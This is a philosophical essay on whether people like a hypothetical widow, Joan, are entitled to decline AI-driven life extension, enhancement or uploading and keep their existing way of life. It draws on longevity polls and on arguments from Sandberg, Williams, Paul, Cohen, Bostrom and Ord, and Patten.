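# Opting Out of a World Transformed by AI: The Right to Keep an Existing Way of Life

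## What would it mean to opt out of a world changed by AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing about it concerns whether humanity will survive it and who will control it. A smaller literature assumes that things go well and covers what happens to people who liked their lives as they were. An opt-out is an arrangement that lets a person or group decline the changes and keep living much as before. Religious minorities and indigenous peoples have made versions of this demand for centuries, and political philosophers have argued for nearly as long over what a state owes them. Advanced AI makes the question harder because it could change people themselves more deeply than any earlier change did.

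Four possible changes matter most here. Medicine might end ageing, so that people die only of accident, violence or choice. Cognitive enhancement, through drugs, implants or edited genes, might raise intelligence and reshape character well beyond the present human range. Uploading would mean running a person's mind on a computer. Machines might do all the work that people are now paid to do, leaving people well fed but no longer needed. Nobody knows whether all of this is possible (uploading might produce a copy of the person and leave the original dead), but the question of opting out arises if even one of the four happens.

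In late 2025, an essay that circulated among people who expect such AI proposed a moral "Right to Normalcy", a claim to go on living an ordinary life in a biological body, on Earth, in physical reality. The writer did not want to live in a science-fiction world and expected many others to feel the same. The essay modelled the right on the restraint that outsiders owe the people of North Sentinel Island, who are among the last to keep no contact with modern civilisation, according to Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*. One reader suggested in response that a just utopia should have an "opt-out" button, so that nobody ends up strictly worse off and people can still experience their old lives.

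The right and the button are slightly different proposals. If the aim is to let people keep experiencing their old lives, a perfect simulation would be enough, especially if they could forget having entered it. Some people in these debates think that would be fine. The essay's author wanted the old life to continue physically, which is a coherent preference, just as a woman can care whether her husband is faithful and not only whether he seems to be.

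The author also admitted that "normal" has no precise boundary. Growth of 2 per cent a year is normal for an economy, but at that rate it grows about fifty-fold in two centuries and nearly four-hundred-fold in three, and nobody today would recognise the result. So opting out can't mean stopping all change, and anyone who asks to opt out has to say what she wants to keep.

### Four things a person might want to keep

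Imagine Joan, a 60-year-old widow who lives in a small town and belongs to its parish. She has a daughter and two grandchildren. She works behind the counter of a hardware shop three mornings a week and runs the rota for the parish's funeral teas. She expects to die in her eighties and wants to be buried beside her husband.

Suppose first that Joan asks only to keep her body and mind, without anti-ageing treatment, implants or being uploaded. Everyone else can grant this by leaving her alone, even if they don't know she has asked.

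Joan is asking for more if she wants to keep her daily life, because most of what she does in a week depends on other people taking part. Once machines can run a hardware shop better and more cheaply than people, her job at one lasts only as long as the owner, the customers or the taxpayers choose to bear the cost of employing her, which makes her wage a kind of gift. She may well notice this, and it is not clear that a job that exists to keep her happy is the one she wanted to keep.

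Keeping her community requires still more, because its members can leave. The parish needs a priest, a choir, and enough neighbours who believe roughly what Joan believes and live at roughly her pace. Its funeral teas also depend on people growing old and dying, so they would become rare if the rest of the congregation stopped ageing. To keep the parish as it is, Joan needs her neighbours to refuse the things she refuses. Hardly anyone thinks she may compel them, so her own refusal may not be enough to preserve the part of her life she values most.

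Finally, Joan might want the wider world to stay a human one, with a government of people she could in principle argue with, a night sky with no industry in it, and prospects for her grandchildren that she can understand. Granting this would bind everybody, including people on other continents who want the opposite. The 2025 essay suggested that the right might call for something like the arrangement in *Stratified Utopia*, where ordinary values get the resources near Earth in space and time, and exotic ones get distant galaxies and the far future. That distance would ease much of the conflict, but it would do little for a neighbour of Joan's who wants to be transformed next year and doesn't want to emigrate.

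### What she may ask of others

Knowing what Joan wants to keep doesn't settle what she may require of other people in order to keep it. Philosophers have discussed a smaller version of this problem in a debate about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person so much that she can't know beforehand what they will be like or what she will care about afterwards. Farbod Akhlaghi has argued for a right to discover for oneself who one will become. *Don't Tell Me to Change*, a paper on the right not to have such experiences, adds that this may be more than one right. Part of it is a privilege in the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's sense, which means that a person who has a privilege to do something has no duty not to do it. Another part constrains other people.

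If Joan has only a bare privilege, she does no wrong by refusing to be rejuvenated, but the rest of the town also does no wrong by forcing the treatment on her. She needs at least a liberty, which here means that no one may force her.

Joan may also need protection, which is a claim that others prevent interference. A relative might slip something into her tea. A company might target her with a stream of persuasion that no human could resist, and it is hard to say whether someone who gives in to that has chosen anything. Protection costs money and needs an authority with the power to enforce it. It also requires a line between interfering with Joan and making her an offer, which is hard to draw. It seems fine to give a mathematics textbook to someone who wishes she were better at mathematics, but not to saturate people with persuasion when they have asked to be left alone, and many cases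 fall between the two.

A claim to support goes further, because others must supply what Joan needs for her way of life. Even her smallest demand eventually becomes a claim of this kind. If she keeps her ageing body, at 85 she will want a surgeon who can replace an 85-year-old's hip, in a society where hardly anyone else grows old and medical schools may have little reason to teach the skill. Someone would have to train that surgeon for a few patients who could have been cured of old age.

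A person can consistently accept the liberty and reject the claim to support, as a libertarian probably would. So some apparent agreement about opting out may be shallow. People who say that of course anyone may opt out are probably thinking of the liberty, while those who doubt that an opt-out would be worth much are usually thinking of support.

Joan's wishes could mean either her actual preference or her extrapolated preference. Her refusal is her actual preference, which is what she wants now, with her current beliefs and character. Her extrapolated preference is what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had reflected longer. The two could differ, since Joan has never met a healthy woman of 140 and might think differently if her sister were one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on extrapolated preferences and would have an AI act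 on the ones humanity shares.

### How many people say they would refuse?

Polls suggest that many people would side with Joan, although the share varies widely with the question. Most of the evidence concerns longer life, and people refuse most often when the question names a very long lifespan. In May 2026 the polling firm Odoxa asked 1,005 French adults online whether they would want to live past 150 if they could do so in good health. According to Bénin Web TV's *Sondage : vivre jusqu'à 150 ans ?* (2026), 56 per cent said no. Support was lowest among people aged 65 and over, at 33 per cent, and was 45 per cent in Joan's age group, 50 to 64. These results call for some caution because one of the poll's sponsors was a publisher selling a book on extreme longevity.

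Singaporeans look more conservative still. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analysed answers from 2,003 adults interviewed at home in mid-2024. Asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health "forever", about 65 per cent chose the 60-to-90 range, and only about 8 per cent wanted to live beyond 120.

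Most of the refusals disappear when pollsters ask about a treatment instead and leave out the large number. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires asked Argentines about a safe therapy that would restore the physical condition of a thirty-year-old. Infobae's *El 89% de los argentinos cree que la ciencia logrará extender la* (2026) reported that 52 per cent would accept it and another 35 per cent would consider it, leaving at most 13 per cent who would refuse it outright. Only 27 per cent would accept a therapy for living indefinitely.

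American answers follow a similar pattern. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, describes a survey of 1,000 adults that National Geographic commissioned. In it 61 per cent would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could, and 42 per cent would take a daily pill to reprogram their cells if the drug regulator approved one. Habertürk's *Birkaç yıl daha fazla yaşamak uğruna hayatımızdan neleri çıkarmaya hazırız?* gives a further figure from the same survey: 13 per cent did not want to extend their lives under any condition. (The match with Argentina is probably a coincidence, since the questions were different.)

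Someone who kept her age paused at 60 could easily live past 150. So many people seem to reject a very long life while accepting the means to one. That isn't necessarily foolish. A 47-year-old respondent who says "90" is choosing a total lifespan, which she will almost never have to do in real life. If she is fit and well at 89, she will decide whether she wants another year, and she will face the same decision at 90.

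Rosenthal and colleagues found some evidence that the total is a poor guide to what people would do. About a third of their respondents were willing to take medicines such as metformin, a diabetes drug that might also slow ageing, but this willingness was unrelated to how long they wanted to live. It was associated with worry about chronic disease and with the belief that the drugs work. This is a fairly weak test, because the researchers described the drugs as a way to "optimize health" and did not mention longer life.

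Many people want a longer life if they are promised good health. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of the longevity field, cites a study by Donner and colleagues in which 65.3 per cent of participants preferred to live only to 85 when their health was not guaranteed. With physical and mental health guaranteed, 79.7 per cent wanted to live past 120 and 53.1 per cent wanted no limit. But most of the Singaporeans, who were given the same guarantee, still wanted to live no longer than 90. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that culture plays a part, which seems plausible, though differences in who took part and in the answers on offer could matter too.

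A person's choice about their body can also depend on their community. In the Argentine survey, 54 per cent would accept a much longer life only if the people they love could have one. For these respondents, offering a longer life to Joan alone would be different from offering it to Joan, her daughter and the choir.

This reluctance is not new. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. Neergaard (2013) reported that 56 per cent said no, while two-thirds expected most other people to want them. If the respondents meant what they said, a majority would have refused, and many of that majority must have wrongly thought they were in the minority. That kind of mistake could do real damage to a place like Joan's parish, because a person who believes that everyone else is about to leave has less reason to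 stay. In 2021 two University of Texas researchers, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey, asked roughly 900 American adults whether they would take a hypothetical treatment that would let them live forever. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill*, 33 per cent said they would, 42 per cent said they would not, and the rest were unsure.

These answers are actual preferences about things that nobody can yet buy. They are decent evidence that a sizeable group would want some kind of opt-out, but not of how many would still want one after watching their friends grow younger. We can also learn very little from them about attitudes to cognitive enhancement or uploading. The closest finding is that 15 per cent of Argentines would accept "digital continuity", but that meant an AI that preserves their memories and talks to their families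 after they have died, which few people would count as staying alive.

Some of those who refuse want more than an opt-out. In the French poll, 71 per cent thought that such an extension of life would be bad for humanity, and 49 per cent wanted to ban the technology outright. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 how the treatments would affect society, 51 per cent expected them to be a bad thing and 41 per cent a good one. A right to refuse would not address most of the complaint of a person who favours a ban, because she objects to a world in which other people accept the treatments.

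## Why might people be entitled to keep the lives they have?

Many people would refuse a much longer life, but that doesn't show that anyone has to respect their refusal. Philosophers have offered several reasons to think that someone like Joan is entitled to decline transformation, meaning a deep change to her body, mind, lifespan or surroundings. These reasons support protecting different parts of her life, and the one that would most protect her community is also the most disputed.

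### Control over one's own body

The most direct argument comes from Anders Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), which defends a right to modify one's own body according to one's desires. Sandberg is a transhumanist, meaning he favours using technology to take people beyond their present limits, but he thinks the same right covers people who want to stay as they are.

He builds one right out of another. His starting premise is that people have a right to live and to seek happiness. They can exercise neither without freedom to act, since they disagree about what happiness is and how to get it. And freedom is worth little to someone whose body is under another person's control, because whoever can threaten her body can make her do almost anything. So each person has a right to her own body, and Sandberg concludes that nobody may force her to change it or stop her from changing it. Since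 thinking depends on the brain, he extends the right to the mind. (John Stuart Mill had reached a similar conclusion from the good effects of leaving people free.)

His best example concerns disability. Suppose new treatments could restore function to many disabled people, and a health official wants to cure all of them to save money. Many would gladly accept, but others have built a life and a self-image around the disability and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg thinks the official would wrong them by forcing it on them, even if society gained. When a reader picked out the idea of a "right to remain handicapped", Sandberg replied in *Re: Morphological Freedom* (2001) that the right was important and that some transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting it. Joan at 85 would be in much the same position, as one of the few people left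 with an expensive and curable condition.

This argument works well as a defence of Joan's body. Some readers will doubt the derivation, since a right to seek happiness doesn't obviously include a right to everything that helps achieve it. But they can accept the ban on force for other reasons, and nearly everyone does.

Morphological freedom does less to protect the other things Joan wants to keep. Sandberg calls it a negative right, so it gives her no claim to support, such as a surgeon for her hip. He seems to want slightly more than this, though. He notes that the official could stop forcing people to take the cure and instead denounce those who decline it as irresponsible and a waste of public money, so he asks for legal protection against discrimination. Such a law would restrict how other people treat Joan, which goes beyond leaving her alone.

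Everyone else in the parish has the same right, so Joan can't invoke it against choir members who want to stop ageing. Sandberg sees this as an advantage because people who want to change and people who don't will both have an interest in defending the same law. That is a good political point, but it doesn't help the French respondents who wanted a ban.

Sandberg also limits his case to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special problem. Those changes may matter most with advanced AI, since a treatment that alters what Joan wants could also make her approve of it. He says no social circumstances could justify overriding the right, which would rule out compulsory vaccination even in a lethal epidemic. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that this absolutist position could endanger future generations.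 Her objection applies mainly to people who alter genes their children will inherit, and much less to people who refuse.

### Surviving as the same person

A right over one's body explains why nobody may force a transformation on Joan, but not why the transformation might be bad for her if it would leave her healthier and cleverer. One explanation is that the woman who enjoys those benefits might not be Joan in any sense that Joan cares about.

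The English philosopher Bernard Williams supplied the main idea in the 1970s. Some of a person's desires assume that she will be alive, as when Joan wants painkillers for her hip. Others give her a reason to be alive in the first place, and Williams called these categorical desires. Joan's wish to see her grandchildren grow up is one. Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir, stays 42 for three hundred years and ends up bored and cold. He set two conditions on a future that a person could have reason to want: she must be the one who lives it, and it must connect suitably with the aims that now make her want to survive. An argument for Joan's entitlement could go like this:

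1. Joan's reason to go on living lies in her projects and attachments.
2. A future answers to that reason only if whoever lives it still cares about them, or about something that grew out of them.
3. A deep enough change to her mind would leave someone who doesn't.
4. So anyone who imposed such a change would take from her much of what death would take, and would wrong her in a similar way.

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, has done a lot to defend the third step. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for human beings but not for beings of a very different kind. Radical enhancement, which would raise a person's abilities far beyond the human range, could cut her off from what she has good reason to value now. If Joan's mind became a thousand times more powerful, the funeral-tea rota might bore her as much as a toddler's stacking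 cups bore an adult. She probably wouldn't mind, but that doesn't settle whether the change was good for her, because it also altered the standards she uses to judge it. Agar doesn't object to moderate enhancement.

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the comparison with death more bluntly. Its writer imagines becoming Mike, a middle-aged farmer in Iowa, and losing all trace of the previous self. The writer would consider this almost as bad as dying, even though Mike is happy.

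Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, concede that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original person. But they point out that children's minds also grow enormously, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for children. The comparison is fair for slow changes that a person can make sense of as they happen. It is less convincing for Joan at 60, who has far more commitments to lose than a four-year-old does.

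The argument from survival gives Joan a strong complaint against anyone who redesigns her mind, but very little reason to refuse a doctor's offer of another twenty years. A treatment that stopped her joints and arteries from ageing would leave her projects intact and give her more time for them. If at 84 she badly wants to see a great-granddaughter grow up, that categorical desire is a reason to take the treatment. Williams did think that an endless life would eventually either bore a person or change her into someone with different aims. But that worry is about living for centuries, and critics have replied that whether boredom ever sets in depends on the individual.

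### Choices nobody can assess beforehand

Joan might answer that she can't tell whether she would still be herself after the change, and that this is a good enough reason to leave the decision to her. The American philosopher L. A. Paul gives the best-known account of such transformative experiences in *Transformative Experience* (2014). One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like.

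Paul argues that a person ordinarily chooses rationally by comparing how good each outcome would be for her. Before a transformative experience, she can't work out how good it would be from the inside, so she can't rationally choose it on that basis. To turn this into an entitlement, we also need the premise that if nobody can work out how good the experience would be for Joan, nobody has the standing to overrule her. That seems plausible, but it goes beyond Paul's argument, which is about rational choice and not about rights.

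The same reasoning applies to refusal. Paul's main example is having a child, and she draws the same conclusion about people who stay childless because they are sure they know what parenthood would be like for them. If Joan says she knows she would hate being 140, she is claiming knowledge that Paul thinks she can't have. Refusing would also lead to a life Joan doesn't know, because she has never been 85 and frail, let alone in a town where everyone else is fit.

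Critics of Paul reply that people can learn from what happened to others. Suppose ten thousand widows much like Joan had taken the treatment and 97 per cent were glad. That would be very good evidence if the treatment only stopped ageing, and Joan would be unwise to ignore it. But it would be much weaker evidence if the treatment altered character, because the treatment itself might have made them glad, just as becoming vampires might have made the vampires happy.

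The remaining argument is for caution about irreversible changes. Joan can decline rejuvenation at 60 and accept it at 70 if the offer is still open, but she may not be able to undo an upload. This supports refusing for now rather than permanently. The argument depends on refusal being reversible, which it would not be if a treatment worked only before the age of 65.

### Keeping what already exists

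None of these arguments justifies protecting a parish. The most promising argument for doing so comes from G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher who came to agree with conservatives on one point. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

Cohen's central distinction is between valuing a particular thing and valuing the amount of value it carries. Someone who cares only about the amount should be happy to swap a painting for a slightly better one, while someone who values that particular painting will want to keep it. Most people value those they love in this second way. A wife who was always ready to trade her husband for a man with the same virtues and a better temper would seem to us not to love him at all. Cohen also argued for conserving things because people have personal ties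 to them, and because people should accept some things as given instead of trying to master everything.

In Joan's case, the argument's first premise is that her parish is valuable. People have reason to preserve particular valuable things, not just to maximise total value. Transformation would destroy the parish, even if something better replaced it. So people have a reason to prevent or soften the loss, though such a reason is weaker than a right.

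How much weaker depends on the size of the bias. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which the essay reappeared, expresses it as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. People should make the exchange only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose the parish is worth 100 and gets an extra 20. The town should then turn down a replacement worth 115 but accept one worth 130. Cohen gave no figure, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far the conservative consideration should prevail over others. People who expect a lot from advanced AI expect replacements worth far more than 130. On Cohen's view, they would be right to go ahead if the replacements were that good.

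Bader uses this structure to argue against Cohen. Suppose the town wrongly accepts the replacement worth 115. That replacement now exists and gets its own extra 20, so the town shouldn't switch to the one worth 130, even though that was the right choice at the start. For Joan, this implies that once a transformed society has existed for a generation, Cohen's reasoning protects it against anyone who wants the parish back.

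Many people with conservative instincts think we can have reason to restore valuable things we have lost, as well as to keep the ones we have. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, discusses Jacob Nebel's example, in which someone has recently replaced All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, with something very slightly better, and Cohen can restore it by pressing a button. Surely he has a conservative reason to press it. Quigley explains this by basing conservatism on attachment. People grow attached to the things that make up their lives, and losing them hurts. The attachment fades gradually after the loss, which is why it makes sense to restore something for a while but not indefinitely. He thinks the conservative disposition is worth having because people who always strive for something better are rarely content.

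This version suits Joan better than Cohen's because it bases the claim on the people who would suffer the loss. It also makes the claim easier to satisfy. If the problem is the pain of losing the parish, a slow transition might satisfy the claim, which would also weaken as the parishioners died or moved on. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge actions by their results can accommodate many of Cohen's cases too, by counting a thing's history as part of its value.

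Cohen, an egalitarian, did not want to conserve injustice, because the bias covers only what is valuable. If Joan's parish stayed full only because its poorer members couldn't afford to stop ageing, Cohen would see nothing there to protect. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson finds a tension between this egalitarianism, which condemns inequalities due to luck, and appreciation of the world as given. Traditional communities face this tension because their members inherit a lot by luck, including their place in the community.

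Anyone who uses Cohen to defend an ordinary lifespan faces a further problem, because Joan is herself a particular valuable thing. When one generation dies and another replaces it, the world loses particular people, and someone who minds losing particular things should mind this more than almost anything. So Cohen's view seems to favour keeping the parishioners alive, even if they would then hold far fewer funeral teas.

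### An 80-year life and the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much resistance to enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and under 6 per cent wanted the more reliable service. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

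Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. They developed it mainly for intelligence but also apply it to lifespan. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse overall, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would be better. For example, someone might say that healthy lives much longer than 80 years would be bad. Almost everyone who is asked whether it would be better if people lived healthily only to 60 says no. Someone who gives both answers must think that 80 is a local optimum, a point from which a move either way makes things worse. But few of the many possible lifespans can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were among them. Unless she can explain why it is, we should suspect status quo bias.

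The President's Council on Bioethics, an American government panel, came close to applying the test to itself. It expressed many doubts about much longer lives and asked whether longevity had already gone too far. But it also said that it would not favour shortening lifespans and did not think the present average ideal. American life expectancy had risen by thirty years over the previous century, so someone in 1900 could have raised similar doubts about the lives the council's members were leading.

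People may have good reason to keep the lives they have if changing them would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which the United States may be right not to adopt, even though it is better, because switching would cost so much. Longer lives would disrupt pensions, careers, inheritance and marriage. Bostrom and Ord answer that such disruption happens once while the benefits are permanent, and they offer a second test that takes the disruption into account. Suppose a pollutant is about to cut healthy lives from 80 years to 60, and a treatment that slows ageing restores the missing twenty. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, and people can now expect to reach 100. If they shouldn't take up heavy smoking to get back to 80, it is hard to see why slowing ageing would have been bad without the pollutant.

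This is a strong argument against the view that 80 is the best length for a human life. It is weaker when applied to Joan, because even if the benefits outweigh the harms in total, they may go mostly to other people while she spends her remaining years in the disruption. She might also have a good reason to prefer 80, since the people around her live to about that age. If sharing a lifespan with her family and neighbours matters to her, then changing hers in either direction while theirs stayed the same would make things worse. The Argentines who would accept a much longer life only if their loved ones could have one seem to think this way. But if the people around her all began living to 150, the same reason would support 150.

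Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore a stronger objection to refusing to live to 90 than to refusing to live to 1,000. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful over a narrower range than they recognise.

Defenders of Cohen have a more ambitious reply. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational if existing valuable things merit special weight. A conservative can then oppose change in either direction because it would destroy something that exists, without believing that the present state happens to be the best one. *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that this turns a known bias into a theory. The objection has some force, but it is incomplete, since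 it would also make it a bias for people to love their own children more than better-behaved ones. The more serious difficulty is that Cohen's bias is a reasonable defence of things and people, and a lifespan of 80 years is neither. An extra decade of healthy life doesn't destroy Joan or, by itself, her parish.

Bostrom and Ord's test concerns whether a change would have good consequences. They leave open whether there are moral limits on how anyone may bring those consequences about, so Joan could fail the test and still be entitled to refuse the treatment.

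### No worse off than what?

A different argument starts from the premise that a society may not bring in a great change that leaves some people worse off against their will. The second premise is that Joan would be worse off if the town changed around her and she had no way to keep her old life. The conclusion is that society owes her an opt-out, whether or not her old life was especially valuable.

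Both premises depend on a comparison with some baseline. Robert Nozick faced the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when he asked whether people who claim unowned land leave everyone else worse off, and he admitted that choosing the baseline needed more work than he had given it. At least three baselines are possible here. Suppose Joan lived on $30,000 a year before transformative AI, and average income has since risen to $300,000. The government offers her a place in an enclave, a community that keeps the older way of life, where she would have $30,000 a year, her job at the hardware shop and the medicine of 2025.

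If the baseline is life before AI, the offer is nearly good enough. It falls short if the choir has left, because Joan used to have one, and someone would have to replace it or compensate her. In other ways this baseline requires very little. If her grandson in the enclave developed leukaemia and a ten-dollar pill outside could cure him, the government could withhold the pill and correctly say that he was no worse off than he would have been in 2025. This baseline would also preserve old poverty, since someone who had lived on $10,000 would get an enclave with the same standard of living.

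The verdict changes if we compare Joan's life with what it would have been without this particular policy. Suppose the policy licenses rejuvenation clinics, and the choir would otherwise have gone abroad for treatment. Joan loses the choir either way, so the policy makes her no worse off and the government owes her nothing. A government could also license the clinics one year, end the subsidy for human shop assistants the next and close the parish school after that, comparing each decision with the situation left by the one before. Joan might then lose nearly everything without any single decision making her much worse off.

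A third baseline is a fair share of the new wealth. If we assume for simplicity that fair means equal, Joan is entitled to $300,000 a year, and the enclave offer gives her $270,000 less than she is owed, even though she is no poorer than before. With her full share she could pay a surgeon to replace her hip and help to support a priest. But she would have no complaint about the choir, since a share of wealth doesn't include other people's company. She might even be worse off than before AI and have no complaint, if land and human surgeons had become so scarce that her old life now cost $400,000 a year.

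For money, the fair share seems the best of these baselines, because a person's claim on new wealth shouldn't depend on how little she had before. It is a bad baseline for someone's body, since anyone who uploaded Joan by force would wrong her however much he paid her. The choir is the difficult case, because Joan has lost something she had before AI, but the singers had every right to leave. Any compensation would have to come from people who have done nothing wrong, although that is less to ask of them when they have become ten times richer.

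## Must a state that is neutral between ways of life protect the old ones?

Joan's parish could lose its choir without anyone doing wrong. But governments do more than let people choose. They pay for hospitals and schools, and after transformative AI they would probably pay for some transformation too. Many liberals think the state should be neutral between ways of life, meaning that it should not favour one view of how to live over another. How much this would help Joan depends on what has to be neutral.

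Suppose her town has 10,000 adults. The government offers each of them rejuvenation and a cognitive implant, at a public cost of $20,000 per person, and all but 200 accept. It then closes the hospital ward for old people, which would cost $6 million to keep open for so few patients.

### What has to be neutral

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten distinguishes the state's intentions in adopting a policy, the policy itself, and the effects the state can expect it to have. Philosophers have usually wanted either the intentions or the effects to be neutral, but Patten wants the policy itself to be neutral.

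A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement that some way of life is better or worse than another. The town isn't neutral if it pays for implants because it thinks enhanced people lead better lives, but it is neutral if it pays for rejuvenation because rejuvenated people cost less to look after, and Joan then has no complaint. Patten thinks this version permits too much. A legislature could establish the majority's church to make people readier to obey the law, since that reason involves no view about whether the religion is true. Yet an established church is the standard example of a state taking sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a possible repair, which also forbids the state to pursue a neutral goal by deliberately promoting some ways of life over others.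 The town then couldn't save money by luring people out of the parish, but it could still fund rejuvenation for other reasons and accept the parish's decline as a side effect.

A state violates neutrality of effect when its policy makes one way of life more successful, compared with some baseline, and it does not do as much for the rivals. Success can mean how many people follow a way of life or how easily they can do so. The town fails by either measure. To make up for this, it would have to find the $6 million for the ward, and probably a good deal more. But almost no policy passes this test. Freedom of religion, for example, makes it harder for a dull church to keep its members, and liberals don't think anyone should compensate the church.

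Patten's own version, neutrality of treatment, compares how much the state helps or hinders each way of life. He imagines a council that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a game. The council has still treated both groups neutrally, because it gave them the same permission.

In Joan's town, equal treatment would mean spending $20,000 on each of the 200 people who refused, or $4 million in all. That would leave the ward $2 million short. So justification may require the town to spend nothing on these people, treatment requires $4 million, and effect requires at least $6 million. (Patten doesn't say how to measure equal help in every case. Equal money per person seems the natural measure here, although it is hard on small groups, because a ward costs nearly as much for 200 people as for 300.)

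The government might reply that its policy was neutral all along. Patten allows a state to provide things that are useful in nearly every way of life, such as a fire brigade, and he treats basic health care as a less pure case. A government in Argentina could fairly argue that rejuvenation is useful in this way, since few Argentines refused such a therapy outright. That argument would be much harder to make for an implant that changed people's characters.

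De Vries (2020) doubts that any version of this equal help can work, arguing that states cannot avoid advantaging some ways of life more than others and that attempts to even out the help fail to respect citizens as moral equals. De Vries does accept a form of neutrality based on lotteries in a more limited set of cases.

### Why should the state be neutral at all?

Defenders of state neutrality see it as religious tolerance extended to every question about how to live, according to Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), which rejects neutrality. The liberal philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people who think freely will go on disagreeing about the good life. Since the state coerces all of them, he thought its basic principles should rest on reasons they could all accept. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in 1978 that a government fails to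 treat its citizens as equals if it prefers one view of the good life to another.

Critics reply that this confuses respect for people with respect for their opinions. A government could respect Joan by giving her sound reasons to accept the implant, since she can weigh reasons and change her mind. Defenders answer that a faith or a way of life is so much a part of who someone is that a state that publicly disparages it ranks that person below other citizens. That seems right about Joan's parish, though not about every preference she has.

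Rawls later restricted neutrality to constitutional essentials, so it might not cover the town's health budget. But Patten finds a more useful argument in what Rawls wrote about tax. Rawls thought that once income is justly distributed, it is unfair to tax some people for extras that only others want. Patten's example is an expensive lacrosse stadium. Anybody may take up lacrosse, but a taxpayer who doesn't care for the game has less left to spend on the life she does want. Patten says she has lost a fair opportunity for self-determination, which he thinks matters most for commitments such as religion, family and community.

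The same argument applies when the state is right about which life is better. Suppose enhancement is an improvement, and a subsidy persuades 120 of the 200 to accept it. The 80 who still refuse have helped pay for the subsidy, and they must now support the priest without the others. If he costs $60,000 a year, each person's share rises from $300 to $750. The policy makes the old life harder for people who can't or won't change, even though it helps those who do.

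This objection to subsidised enhancement is strong but not decisive, because neutrality, as Patten understands it, is a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. If only the rich could afford implants and everyone else became their permanent inferiors, justice would require the subsidy, so it would no longer be an extra like the stadium. The objection also no longer applies if there is no subsidy. If the 120 had paid for their own treatment, the remaining 80 would still pay just as much for the priest, but they would have no complaint against the state.

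### Raz and the survival of good options

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought neutrality was a mistake. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of valuable options, and that the state may support good ways of life and discourage worthless ones. His view, a form of perfectionism, didn't require the state to push everyone towards the same life, because he thought there were many good ways to live that no single scale could rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that strict neutrality would threaten many cherished parts of a culture.

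A minister who agreed with Raz could decide to save the parish. In *Multiculturalism*, Raz argues that the options that matter most, such as occupations, friendships and family roles, exist only within shared practices. If the practices die out, so do the options. People learn these practices by living among others who already know them, so Joan couldn't keep her funeral teas going with just a written manual and a hall.

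The minister could add that Joan is 60. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses a man who has built his life around a family farm and loses it to market competition. Plenty of other jobs may remain, but they don't let him carry on with the life he chose. Wall calls the options a person needs to carry on with her chosen life her vital options, and he quotes Raz's remark that people find it harder to abandon their projects the longer they have been committed to them. Too much rapid change can therefore reduce a person's autonomy even while it gives her more options.

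Another minister could agree with Raz and still fund the clinics. Raz allowed the state to promote valuable options, and enhanced people might be able to enjoy music, mathematics and friendships that no unenhanced person could. He also denied that multiculturalism meant "fossilizing" cultures. He saw nothing wrong with a culture disappearing if it did so gradually, without coercion, and not as a result of disrespect. He did not think multiculturalism suited groups that could no longer sustain themselves because most of their young people wanted to assimilate, and the parish could easily be such a group in thirty years.

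Raz also observed that a practice can change its meaning when its surroundings change. His example is a community that gives men and women different roles and then moves to a society that rejects such divisions. Its young people may come to see the roles as oppressive, whatever their elders intended. Young people in a parish that lets its members die at 85 might likewise come to see this practice as oppressive once they have friends whose grandparents are fit at 130.

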